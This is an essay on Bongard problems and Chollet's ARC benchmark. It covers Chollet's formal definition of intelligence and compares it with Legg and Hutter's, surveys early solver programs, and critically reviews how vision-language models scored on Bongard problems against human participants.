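# Bongard problems, Chollet's ARC and the measurement of general intelligence

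## What a Bongard problem asks of a solver

A Bongard problem consists of twelve pictures in two sets of six, and the solver has to state the rule that separates the sets. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science use these puzzles to study rule induction, which means inferring a general rule from a few examples. Because each puzzle has a new rule, they also seem like a way to test fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which psychologists distinguish from acquired knowledge and skill. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of grid puzzles, in 2019 with a similar aim.

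Mikhail Bongard (1924–1971) was a Soviet computer scientist who worked on pattern recognition, which means getting a machine to sort objects into classes. His 100 problems appeared in an appendix to his 1967 book, published in English as *Pattern Recognition* in 1970. In the preface, Bongard shares the credit for the book's ideas with three colleagues, Maksimov, Smirnov and Vaintsvaig.

According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bongard complained that engineers could build machines for particular tasks such as chess, but nobody had made progress in imitating the human ability to adapt to new situations. His puzzles illustrated the problem. A common method of the time turned each picture into a point in a many-dimensional space and looked for a flat boundary between the classes. In *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, Linhares (2000) repeats Bongard's comparison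 of the two classes to water and a sponge, which run through each other so that no flat boundary divides them.

### The format and three examples

A Bongard problem consists of twelve framed black-and-white drawings, six on the left of the page and six on the right. In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) describe a solution as two statements. The left statement must be true of all six drawings on the left and none on the right, and the right statement must be true of all six on the right and none on the left. Bongard's own solution to problem no. 3 is "Outline figures | Solid figures".

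In problem no. 6, each picture on the left contains one triangle and each picture on the right contains one quadrilateral, so a solver who thinks of shape or counts corners finds the answer.

In problem no. 8, each figure in the left-hand set lies towards the right edge of its frame, and each figure in the right-hand set lies towards the left edge. Shape is irrelevant, since triangles, circles and other outlines occur in both sets. Rules about position in the frame may be harder for people than they look. Maksimov (1975), in *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns*, reported that his subjects noticed at once how figures lay relative to each other but had difficulty with rules about absolute position.

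The drawings in no. 19 are shapes without ordinary names. Each narrows at some point, and Bongard's answer is that this "neck" is horizontal in the drawings on the left and vertical in those on the right. Any designer of a vision program would think to include shape and position in advance, but might not think of a neck. The *Index of Bongard Problems*, which sorts nearly 400 problems by the concepts in their solutions, lists a neck for only three of them, nos. 18, 19 and 20. Linhares asks how anyone could describe the drawings of no. 19 over a telephone line without having solved the problem. Someone who has solved it can describe them easily by referring to the neck.

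So a solver of no. 19 must come up with the feature before choosing it. Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023), in *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, treat this construction of new descriptions as a key part of human creativity in solving problems. People already know that bottles and animals have necks, so they only have to see that a blob on paper has one too. A program with a fixed list of features cannot do even that unless the list contains something from which it can build the concept of a neck.

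### How the task differs from classification and from Raven's matrices

In image classification, the standard task of computer vision, an engineer fixes a list of classes, collects many labelled examples of each and trains a model to put new images in the right class. A Bongard problem has only twelve pictures, and its rule may occur nowhere else in the collection, so a solver cannot count on learning it from the other 99 problems. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* points out that Bongard also wanted a description in words of what separates the two sets of pictures, which is harder than assigning images to them. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can at least attempt such a description.

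Depeweg and colleagues tried the classification approach to see how it would go wrong. They extracted standard features such as area, position and perimeter from the pictures and fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about those features. For no. 2, which contrasts large figures with small ones, the tree split the pictures by perimeter, which is close to the intended rule. The intended rule for no. 71 is that the left-hand pictures contain a figure inside a figure inside a figure. The tree sorted all twelve of these pictures correctly too, but it used small accidental differences in perimeter rather than nesting.

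Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of fluid intelligence, also present unfamiliar visual patterns. The pictures form a sequence in a grid with one cell missing. The solver works out how the patterns change along the rows and columns, then picks the missing cell from a set of options. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes Raven's matrices as less perceptually rich than Bongard problems but deeper in logical composition. That may help explain why programs made early progress on them. A model by Ragni and Neubert solved 66 of 72 problems that the two researchers had based on Raven's tests.

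Maksimov observed that in a multiple-choice test of visual analogies, a program only has to find which of the five options satisfies the conditions, so it can consider rules in any order. A Bongard problem has no options to check against, so a program that tries rules in an unnatural order will stop at an unnatural answer.

### Many rules fit

Any two finite sets of different pictures differ in more than one way. The rule "is one of these six drawings" separates the sets perfectly but is useless. Less trivial rules will also fit by accident. Suppose a solver has a stock of yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the intended rule, each as likely to be true as false of any picture. The chance that one of them is true of all six pictures on one side and false of all six on the other is 2/2¹², or 1 in 2,048. A solver with 10,000 such features should expect about five to fit. A richer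 vocabulary of features therefore produces more false solutions, but a poor vocabulary is not enough, as we saw with no. 19.

Maksimov's program worked on pictures of 45 by 64 points and had a stock of simple operations. Some redrew a picture by, for example, filling in an outline or filling the convex hull, the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the figure. Others broke the picture into parts, measured area, slope or position, or split the measurements into groups wherever there was a clear gap between them. The program chained these operations in a fixed order and kept the results. It stopped when it found a yes-or-no property that was true of every picture in one class and false of every picture in the other, and the chain of operations that led to this property was the rule.

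Maksimov tested the program on 48 problems of his own, most with four pictures a side, and on many of them he let it keep running after it found a first solution. It produced 24 rules that fitted one problem and 60 that fitted another, though for the second it had only one labelled picture from each class. Many of the rules were synonyms, such as "there is a point on the left" and "the number of points on the left is one". He called the rest superstitions. In problem no. 28 of his set, the white figures lie on the left in one class and on the right in the other. One superstition for this problem was, roughly, to merge the outlined figures into a single picture, fill in the outlines, and look at the horizontal position of the centre of gravity. This rule fits the training pictures, but nobody would propose it.

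Superstitions never came first in Maksimov's experiments, because the program tried short chains early and discarded roundabout ways of reaching a result it already had. This also limited the range of problems it could solve. Maksimov reported that the program could solve some problems that people find very complicated, but sometimes could not learn to tell a triangle from a square, a task very close to Bongard's problem no. 6.

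Linhares finds ambiguity at an earlier stage, in the description of the pictures. A triangle is one object in no. 6 but has to count as three line segments in no. 91. A line continues through a crossing in no. 85, while in no. 87 the crossing divides it in two. No. 97 has a triangle made of circles and a circle made of triangles. The right description of a frame therefore depends on the other eleven frames, and Linhares concludes that no separate perception module could describe each picture once and pass the result to a reasoning module. He was mainly criticizing RF4, a program by Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano that reportedly solved 41 of the 100 problems. Its users had already done much of the perceptual work by typing in the figures as circles, triangles and polygons.

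The argument holds against a module that produces one fixed description of each picture. It is weaker against a system that generates several descriptions of each picture and chooses among them as it searches for a rule, although such a system still has to generate the right description.

### Guessing what the designer meant

Bongard varied the irrelevant features of his examples on purpose so that wrong rules would fail, and removing a single picture sometimes leaves the intended rule in doubt. *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints* (Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel, 2024) builds on this by treating a problem as a message from a designer who wants the solver to succeed. The solver then looks for the rule that such a designer would have illustrated with these twelve pictures.

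The earlier version of the work gives the details. Image processing first finds the separate figures in each frame and measures their size, position, colour and so on. A formal grammar then defines every rule the system can consider. "There is a triangle on the left", for example, becomes LEFT: ∃(TRIANGLES). The system scores each rule R against the pictures E by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | E) ∝ P(E | R) × P(R)

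The prior, P(R), is higher for short rules and for rules that reuse the same parts. The likelihood, P(E | R), is zero unless the rule holds for all six pictures on its side and for none on the other. It is also zero if the pictures would convey the rule poorly. For example, a rule that mentions triangles is excluded when no picture contains one, because a helpful designer would have drawn at least one. Depeweg and colleagues could not get the system to work without this last condition, which removes a large part of the search.

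Problem no. 27 shows what happens when two rules pass every test. Bongard's solution is "more solid figures" on the left and "more outline figures" on the right. For the right-hand side the system's sampling turned up both of these:

- there are more outline figures than solid figures;
- there are more outline figures than circles.

Both rules are true of all six pictures on the right and false of all six on the left, but they can classify a new picture differently. Suppose a thirteenth picture has three outlined circles and one solid triangle. It belongs on the right by Bongard's rule, because it has more outline figures than solid ones, but not by the other rule, because it has as many circles as outline figures.

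The system ranked the rule about circles higher because of its prior. The grammar has 17 ways of specifying a set of figures. The rule about circles uses three of them once each (OUTLINE, FIGURES, CIRCLES), which contributes a factor of 1/(17 × 18 × 19). Bongard's rule needs four steps, because "solid figures" takes two where "circles" takes one. It uses FIGURES twice, which adds a factor of 2 for reuse, so its contribution is 2/(17 × 18 × 19 × 20). Everything else is equal, so the prior favours the rule about circles by ten to one. Sampling produced almost the same ratio, 21 per cent to 2 per cent. A person would probably prefer Bongard's rule, because "more solid" and "more outline" are two answers to the same question. The system scores the left and right rules separately, so this connection doesn't affect the ranking.

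Depeweg and colleagues tested only the 39 problems whose solutions the grammar could express, which excluded no. 19. The three of them decided whether each rule was reasonable and judged 35 of the 39 solved. The published version also reports reasonable agreement with Bongard's solutions on 35 problems. That is about a third of the collection, and the vocabulary was chosen with the collection in view. One of the failures supports Linhares's argument. The rule in no. 66 concerns unconnected circles, but the system treats joined circles as a single object and cannot detect the circles within it, so it reached an acceptable rule about "figures" for the wrong reason.

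### Phaeaco and Hofstadter's claim

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the problems famous by discussing them at length in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He wrote that the skill of solving them lies "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", if such a thing exists. He also sketched a program to solve them, modeled on the speech-understanding system HEARSAY-II, but Linhares reports that he did not build it.

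Hofstadter's student Harry Foundalis later built a program to solve Bongard problems, which he presented in *PHAEACO* (2006), his doctoral dissertation at Indiana University. Like Maksimov's program, Phaeaco starts from the image. Its long-term memory is a network of linked concepts of a kind that Hofstadter's group had designed for programs that make analogies. By November 2006 Phaeaco had solved 15 problems at least some of the time. It solved no. 3 in all 50 runs, no. 6 in 33, no. 8 in 14 and no. 22 in three. Depeweg and colleagues say it reliably solves around ten. Solving more problems was only part of the purpose, since Foundalis, in *Research on the Bongard Problems*, calls them a gateway to the foundations of cognition.

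Hofstadter supported his claim by analyzing the task. A solver has to describe each picture, compare the descriptions, discard details, and start again at another level of generality when nothing matches. Hofstadter likened this to science on a very small scale and thought the same operations underlie the search for patterns in general. The programs provide evidence for one part of his analysis, because each ran into trouble where its descriptions were fixed in advance. But Hofstadter offered no measurements. Even if a task calls on general abilities, people or machines that do well at it may not do well at other tasks, and finding out would require testing them on both.

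The word "pure" is also questionable, because experience affects how hard a problem is. Linhares points out that no. 52 is easy for people because they learn in infancy to follow arrows, and would be very hard for an intelligence that had never seen one. No. 64, which most people find difficult, would be simple for a sonar operator used to seeing ovals as submarines and crosses as mines. Linhares holds that such experience influences solvers but isn't essential, since geometry alone should be enough to solve a valid problem. No. 100 is hard to call pure even in this weaker sense, because solvers must tell apart two letters of the alphabet in varying fonts. Depeweg and colleagues left it out of their test because it requires knowledge of the world.

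## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) considered differences in prior experience, such as whether a solver has ever seen an arrow, a main obstacle to comparing machines with people. He proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for a system's prior knowledge and amount of practice, and he published ARC as a test based on the same ideas.

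### Why skill does not show intelligence

AI researchers have mostly measured progress by skill at particular tasks. Chollet's argument against this runs as follows:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task almost without limit, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data.
2. They can do so without making the system any better at other tasks.
3. Intelligence is a general ability to cope with new tasks, so skill at a known task does not show it.
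4. A measure of intelligence therefore has to control for prior knowledge, for experience, and for how far the test goes beyond them.

Chess is his main example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other things. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, a method that was of no use outside similar board games.

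Training data can have the same effect as built-in knowledge. A program could store situations from a video game in a table, each with a good response, and look up the stored situation closest to the current one. With unlimited play data, developers could fill the table densely enough for the program to play well, even though it could barely generalize. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of practice at the game Dota 2 and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of its opening to the public, weaker players found reliable ways to beat it.

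These examples show that a system can be skilled at a task without being general. They leave open whether more data can make a system more general, and Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalize better. He wanted researchers to find out by testing generalization directly.

Giving machines human intelligence tests does not solve the problem. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of a kind found in such tests. In Chollet's view, Evans solved them himself, because he worked out the method and wrote it as a program. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalization, which means handling tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Machine learning researchers usually check only that the system has not seen the test items.

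He also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalizes locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly, and he aimed ARC at this level. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new kinds of task, which in 2019 only humans and possibly some other animals could do.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

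In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one, which defines it as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition considers how well the agent performs, regardless of how it gained that ability.

There are good reasons for the definition to leave out an agent's training history. People who use an AI system to diagnose illness care whether the diagnosis is right, not how many records the system had to learn from. A tester can apply the definition by watching the agent, without knowing how it was trained. Testing across a wide enough range of environments also defeats most of the shortcuts Chollet describes, since no developer can prepare for every environment. Because the definition does not favour human tasks, it could in principle place octopuses, people and machines on a single scale.

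Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task is the goal. His definition is more useful when nobody knows what the next task will be. Two systems may do equally well on every task a tester has thought of, one because its developers prepared it for those tasks and the other because it learns quickly. Only the quick learner is likely to manage a task the tester didn't think of.

Chollet also rejects the single scale, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialized. People can find a nearly optimal short route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He concludes that any measure needs a scope, meaning a chosen range of tasks, and that for now the human range is the only one researchers can assess meaningfully.

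In practice the definitions give similar results if the tester can find tasks that nobody could have prepared for, because an agent that succeeds at many such tasks from a few examples must be learning efficiently. The definitions differ on a system that starts with a lot of relevant knowledge, which may achieve its goals everywhere while learning very little.

### The formula

In the formal version of his definition, Chollet treats intelligence as a property of a learner and skill as a property of the program it produces. The learner, or intelligent system (IS), trains on a task T and outputs a skill program, which the tester then runs on new situations. For a neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

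Chollet measures knowledge by algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s given r as input, so it is small if r already contains most of the information needed to produce s.

Let Sol be the shortest skill program that solves the task, and TrainSol the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training examples. IS₀ is the system before training and ISₜ is the system at step t. C is the curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. Chollet then defines three quantities:

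- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system has at the start: P(IS,T) = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol).
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that reaches the system in training, added up over the steps: E(IS,T,C) = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol).
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing, given the initial system and TrainSol: GD(IS,T,C) = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol).

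Chollet describes the difficulty in words as the share that TrainSol and the initial system explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is also what his discussion requires.

Chollet does not expect that choosing the shortest rule that fits the training data will be enough to handle new cases, and he gives a small example. A learner sees a point at −0.75 labeled "false" and a point at 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if x is greater than 0". This rule fails on the test point, which is at −0.1 and should be labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly.

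The full formula, with Chollet's subscripts written in brackets, is:

I(IS, scope) = Avg over T ∈ scope of [ ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ over C ∈ Cur(T) of ( P(C) · GD(IS,T,C) / (P(IS,T) + E(IS,T,C)) ) ]

- θ(T) is the level of skill at which the task counts as solved. All the other quantities depend on it.
- ω(T) is the value that the tester places on reaching that level.
- Cur(T) is the set of curricula after which the system does reach it.
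- P(C) is the probability of curriculum C. (P(IS,T), in the denominator, is the priors.)
- Avg is the average over all the tasks in the scope.

A second version of the formula replaces the fixed level of skill with the highest level that the system can reach.

In an example with invented numbers, two systems learn one task, for which ω · θ is 1, and each has a single curriculum with probability 1. For both, the difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1. The first system needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs 0.5 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first counts as twice as intelligent because it needs less experience to reach the same skill.

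If the faster learner reached the required skill after only half of its possible curricula, its score would also fall to 1, because failed curricula add nothing to the sum. For a system with the whole solution built in, the task's difficulty would be about 0, so the system would score about 0 even if it performed perfectly. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, that performance would count in full.

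Nobody can calculate such scores for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can compute H for every string, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. The ratios also depend on the programming language used to measure length. A difficulty of 1/100 in one language becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, in a language that adds 1,000,000 to the numerator and denominator. Researchers could agree on a language, but H would still be uncomputable.

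Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. He asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for a comment, and Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon the definition corresponds to. Chollet had presented it in the paper as a definition that could guide research, not as the one true definition. The formula can guide research without being computable, since it specifies which quantities matter and whether each should raise or lower the score.

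### How ARC works

A system's ARC score is the fraction of tasks it solves, so it is not calculated with the formula either. Chollet instead tried to design the tasks to control for priors and experience.

He based the priors on Core Knowledge, a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that humans have a few basic notions from birth or very soon after. ARC assumes four kinds:

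- **Objects.** Solvers can divide a grid into objects by colour or by which cells touch. They assume that an object persists behind noise or behind another object, and that objects can affect each other on contact.
- **Goals.** Many pairs of grids look like the beginning and end of a purposeful process. Chollet thinks this notion is useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- **Numbers.** Solvers can count, compare, sort, add and subtract, with quantities below about ten.
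- **Geometry and topology.** These include lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and the difference between inside and outside.

Chollet excluded language, pictures of real things and learned symbols from ARC, and he gives arrows as an example of the last. Bongard's problems no. 52 (arrows) and no. 100 (letters) would therefore break ARC's rules.

The collection has 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, of which Chollet published 400 and kept 200 private. Each task has an average of 3.3 demonstrations, each consisting of an input grid and the output grid that the rule produces from it. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver receives a new input grid, or occasionally two or three, and has to construct the output from scratch, including its height and width, with every cell correct. The solver has three trials for each test grid and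 learns only whether an answer was correct.

In one task from the paper, the rule is to count the objects of each kind and select the kind that appears most often. Suppose the test grid contains three blue crosses, two red squares and a green line. The solver has to separate the coloured cells into objects, group them by shape, count each group and compare the totals to find that the answer is the cross.

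The rule "choose the blue object" would give the same answer as "choose the most common object", and so would "choose the largest object" if the crosses were largest. Demonstrations in which the most common object is small and red rule out both alternatives. The solver must also work out the form of the answer. If each demonstration output shows only one copy of the chosen object, then an answer grid with all three crosses is wrong.

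To control for experience, Chollet gave each task a fixed set of examples and designed most tasks by hand. If one program could generate them all, a developer could work out how it operated and produce unlimited practice material. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a person can think of only so many truly new tasks in a day.

ARC controls less well for priors. Chollet says that testers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, but they cannot tell from an ARC score how much a system had. The score is a success rate on unfamiliar tasks, which is closer to Legg and Hutter's definition than to Chollet's own formula.

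Chollet also sketched how a program might solve ARC. Its developers would write a small programming language for operations on grids, with Core Knowledge built in. The program would search for combinations of operations that turn every demonstration input into its output, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and use the best three for its three trials. Maksimov and, later, Depeweg and colleagues had tried a similar approach on Bongard-style problems.

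### ARC and Bongard problems

Despite the similarity, it is unclear whether Chollet took the idea from Bongard. His 2019 paper does not mention Bongard in its text or its 102 references. In it, he compares ARC's format to Raven's Progressive Matrices and cites a related effort, José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test, which also draws on algorithmic complexity. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he again compared ARC to Raven's matrices, and he named the psychologist Jean Piaget and the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins as early influences on his thinking. He is not known to have credited Bongard in any interview.

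The evidence therefore shows that ARC resembles Bongard problems, but not that they influenced it. The missing citation doesn't rule out that Chollet knew of them, for instance from Hofstadter's book.

Other writers have discussed ARC and Bongard problems together. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, treats both as idealized domains for studying how machines form abstractions, along with Raven's matrices and the letter puzzles that she and Hofstadter used for their program Copycat. She values such domains because researchers can state exactly what prior knowledge they assume, and she thinks ARC combines some of the advantages of the others. *On Bongard problems and the shape of thought*, a 2025 essay, calls ARC very close to Bongard problems "in spirit". Chollet and Mitchell both spoke at a 2020 NeurIPS tutorial, *Abstraction & Reasoning in AI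 systems*, after ARC had been made public.

In both kinds of puzzle, the solver must work out a new rule each time from a handful of pictures. The most obvious difference is that a Bongard solver answers with a rule in words, which somebody has to judge, while an ARC solver answers with a grid, which a computer can check cell by cell. A correct grid is practically impossible to guess, since a grid of 9 by 10 cells, the median height and width, can be filled in 10⁹⁰ ways. But ARC solvers never have to state their rule, so a correct grid may come from a rule that would fail on another input.

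Bongard-LOGO, a set of 12,000 problems that NVIDIA describes as inspired by Bongard's originals, also makes answers easy to check, because solvers only have to sort pictures into two classes. But a solver who guesses will be right about half the time.

ARC has no negative examples like those in Bongard's opposite set, since every demonstration follows the rule. A single demonstration can still eliminate many wrong rules, because a candidate rule has to reproduce the whole output grid. Some ARC tasks may remain slightly ambiguous, which is one reason Chollet allows three trials.

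ARC demands less of perception than Bongard problems do. A program can read the grid as a table of numbers, without tracing outlines or recognizing a wobbly triangle, and nothing in ARC's format is as hard to extract as the neck in Bongard problem no. 19. Solvers still have to decide what the objects are. In some ARC tasks an object is a group of touching cells, whatever their colours, while in others a change of colour marks the boundary between objects. Linhares's point about Bongard problems applies here too, since the right description of one grid depends on the others.

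Finally, Bongard printed all 100 of his problems, so every later developer could study them before writing a program. By Chollet's standard, Depeweg and colleagues deserve some of the credit for the solutions their system found. ARC keeps 200 tasks private so that developers can't study them beforehand. Mitchell recommends also changing the hidden problems regularly, because developers can gradually fit their systems to a fixed set even without seeing it.

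## How vision-language models do on Bongard problems

The early Bongard programs could use only the vocabulary their developers built in, whereas vision-language models learn theirs from large amounts of text and images. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such models, all from 2024, on the original 100 problems.

### Eight models, 100 problems

The models received each problem as one image containing all twelve pictures and had to state a rule for each side. Each model had three attempts at every problem. GPT-4o, one of the eight models tested, graded the answers against Bongard's solutions. Two human experts also graded 696 answers, and GPT-4o's grades matched theirs 91 per cent of the time. Since several rules can fit a problem, GPT-4o may have marked some valid answers wrong.

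OpenAI's o1 did best, solving an average of 43 problems. The table shows this result in its first column, followed by results from four easier or narrower tests of the same models.

| Model | Stated the rule | Chose it from 100 | Chose it from 10 | Had it among 20 guesses | Sorted all 12 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 72 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 | 52 | 22 |
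| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 | 53 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 | 46 | 30 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 | 49 | 16 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 | 41 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 | 42 | 22 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 | 32 | 15 |

For the multiple-choice tests, Wüst and colleagues gave the models either the solutions to all 100 problems or the right solution and nine others. The full list helped o1 but made GPT-4o slightly worse. All the models did much better with ten options, where a random guess is right one time in ten.

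Choosing the right answer from ten options does not show that a model has found the rule. Problem no. 16, for example, contrasts spirals that turn clockwise with spirals that turn counter-clockwise. GPT-4o chose the right answer in all three attempts. But when Wüst and colleagues showed it the spirals one at a time and asked which way each turned, it answered "clockwise" for all twelve, every time. It could have chosen correctly just by noticing that the pictures contained spirals.

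### Recognizing a rule and proposing one

The question about single spirals came from a separate test of whether models could recognize a rule they had been given. For each problem, the model received the twelve pictures separately and had to choose which side's rule applied to each. In another test, the model had to propose 20 possible rules for the whole problem and succeeded if one of them was right.

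No model solved no. 8, the problem about left and right position in the frame, in any of its three attempts. The two tests show that the models could identify a figure's position when asked but did not propose position as the rule. Seven of the eight placed every picture correctly, and the eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 94 per cent of the time. None had the rule among its 20 guesses, even though the instructions gave a rule about figures in the upper and lower half of the frame as an example.

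Even when given ten rules to choose from, o1 picked the right one for no. 8 in only one of three attempts, and GPT-4o and Claude never did. So failing to think of the rule can't fully explain the models' difficulty with this problem. They may have had trouble relating each figure to its own small frame when all twelve frames appeared in one image. To check whether combining the pictures caused trouble more generally, Wüst and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o and Claude as twelve separate images, but the number of problems solved hardly changed.

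The opposite mismatch, solving a problem but misplacing its pictures, is more surprising. On the stricter count of at least two successes in three attempts, o1 solved 44 problems, but in 28 of them it put at least one picture on the wrong side. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the overall look of the problem without checking it against each picture. Recalling a published solution would have the same effect.

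Some of this mismatch comes from the scoring. A model had to get all twelve pictures right, and one that judged each picture correctly nine times in ten would do so in only 28 per cent of problems (0.9¹²), assuming independent errors. The models also saw each picture alone, with nothing to compare it with. In no. 2, the problem about size, o1 stated the rule every time but misjudged three of the twelve pictures when it saw them this way. o1 also had only one attempt at this test, while the other models had three.

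There were also six problems that o1 did not solve even though it proposed the right rule among its 20 guesses and sorted every picture correctly. It had the necessary abilities but failed to combine them, so generating several rules and checking each against the pictures might help.

### How well people do

The Decoder's *Vision language models struggle to solve simple visual puzzles* covered an earlier version of the study, in which GPT-4o solved the most problems, 21. The article described the puzzles as ones most people can solve intuitively. Wüst and colleagues then tested 30 native English speakers, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept the results of 20 who finished all three sessions and made a serious attempt. They used problem No. 1 as an example, which left 99 for the test.

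These participants solved about 47 problems on average. The best five averaged about 63, and the best single score was 68. Wüst and colleagues conclude that "a significant gap remains" between human and machine visual reasoning. The gap is large for the seven models other than o1, and also between o1 and the best five people. But o1 solved only about four fewer problems than the average participant, a small difference compared with the spread among participants.

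The comparison also depends on the kind of problem:

| Type of rule | Problems | People | Best five people | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 41 | 46% | 60% | 17% |
| Concept (such as triangle or convex) | 30 | 54% | 69% | 77% |
| Number | 15 | 36% | 57% | 42% |
| Same or different | 7 | 47% | 74% | 29% |
| Size | 6 | 53% | 57% | 67% |

o1 beat the average participant on concepts, numbers and sizes, and fell far behind on spatial rules. That is where the evidence for a gap is strongest. Eighteen of the 20 people solved no. 8, which defeated every model. The spirals of no. 16 are a weaker example, although Wüst and colleagues list simple spirals among the concepts that may seem trivial to humans. Only five of their participants stated the rule.

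Low motivation and too little time spent on the problems probably lowered the human scores. Participants who gave up on a problem did so after 49 seconds on average. In an earlier laboratory study by Depeweg and colleagues, university students could not skip a problem until two minutes had passed, and the five who attempted every problem solved 42 of 49 on average. Wüst and colleagues report that their own participants solved 20 of the first 49, though their problem-by-problem results add up to about 25. o1 would look much worse compared with the students, but five students are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

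### Adding programs, and the question of memory

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* tested the approach of proposing rules and then checking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 44 of the 99 problems without help. The researchers then built a system around it that works in three steps:

1. The model proposes twelve rules. As examples, it sees the solutions to the three preceding problems for half of these, and to three random problems for the other half.
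2. For each rule, the model writes short programs that sort pictures by it. Where a program needs a number, such as how long a shape must be to count as "elongated", the model gives a range and a search routine finds the value that sorts the pictures best.
3. If a program sorts at least 90 per cent of the example pictures correctly, the system uses it to judge the rule on pictures held back for the purpose. If none does, the model judges them itself, reasoning in words.

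With this system Claude solved 51 problems, including both no. 8 and no. 16, and GPT-4o improved from 24 to 31. Programs helped most with spatial rules. Given the correct rule and asked which side a held-back picture belonged on, Claude was right on 74 per cent of spatial problems by reasoning in words, 79 per cent with programs and 82 per cent with both.

The researchers describe 51 as the first result above average human accuracy, using the 47 from Wüst and colleagues as the human figure. Claude saw solutions to other problems, however, while the participants had only the one example. Two human raters also accepted one-sided answers from Claude, such as "the shape is positioned on the right side of the image", while Wüst and colleagues required a correct rule for each side. Claude's lead of four problems is too small to outweigh these differences.

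Memorization could also have helped the models, because Foundalis's website gives the solutions to Bongard's problems and these may be in the training data. To check, the researchers swapped the two sides and found that Claude's accuracy barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.8 per cent. They took this as a sign that memorization does not fully explain the results. But they ran the swap only on the task in which the model is given the rule and has to sort pictures by it. Remembering the published solutions would not help there, with or without the swap, so the test provides little evidence about whether Claude recalled its answers when it had to find the rule.

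The failures are better evidence that the models of 2024 did not reliably link each problem to its published solution. If they had, they would have done well at choosing the right answer from a list of 100, but GPT-4o got only 23 problems right. None of the eight models solved No. 8, which is as public as the rest. Memory may still account for some of the successes, and only new problems can rule that out.

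### Is the failure in seeing or in reasoning?

A model may fail a Bongard problem because it cannot recognize what is in the pictures, or because it recognizes enough but cannot work out the rule. Vaishnav and Tammet (2026), in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, tried to separate these causes by replacing the pictures with text. They used Bongard-LOGO, whose drawings all come from short programs in the style of LOGO, a language that moves a pen across a page. A model can therefore read the exact drawing instructions, such as "draw a line of 0.3 units, then turn left by 135 degrees", instead of an image. It gets six examples from each class and must classify a thirteenth drawing.

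Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 50 per cent of 2,000 problems right working from the images, no better than guessing. Twelve language models that instead read the programs used to draw the images averaged 78 per cent on free-form problems, where the rule is a sequence of pen strokes. They averaged 69 per cent on problems built from basic shapes and 61 per cent on those with shapes designed by people. The best, Phi-4-Reasoning, reached 96 per cent on the free-form problems. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that the models' main weakness is how they represent images.

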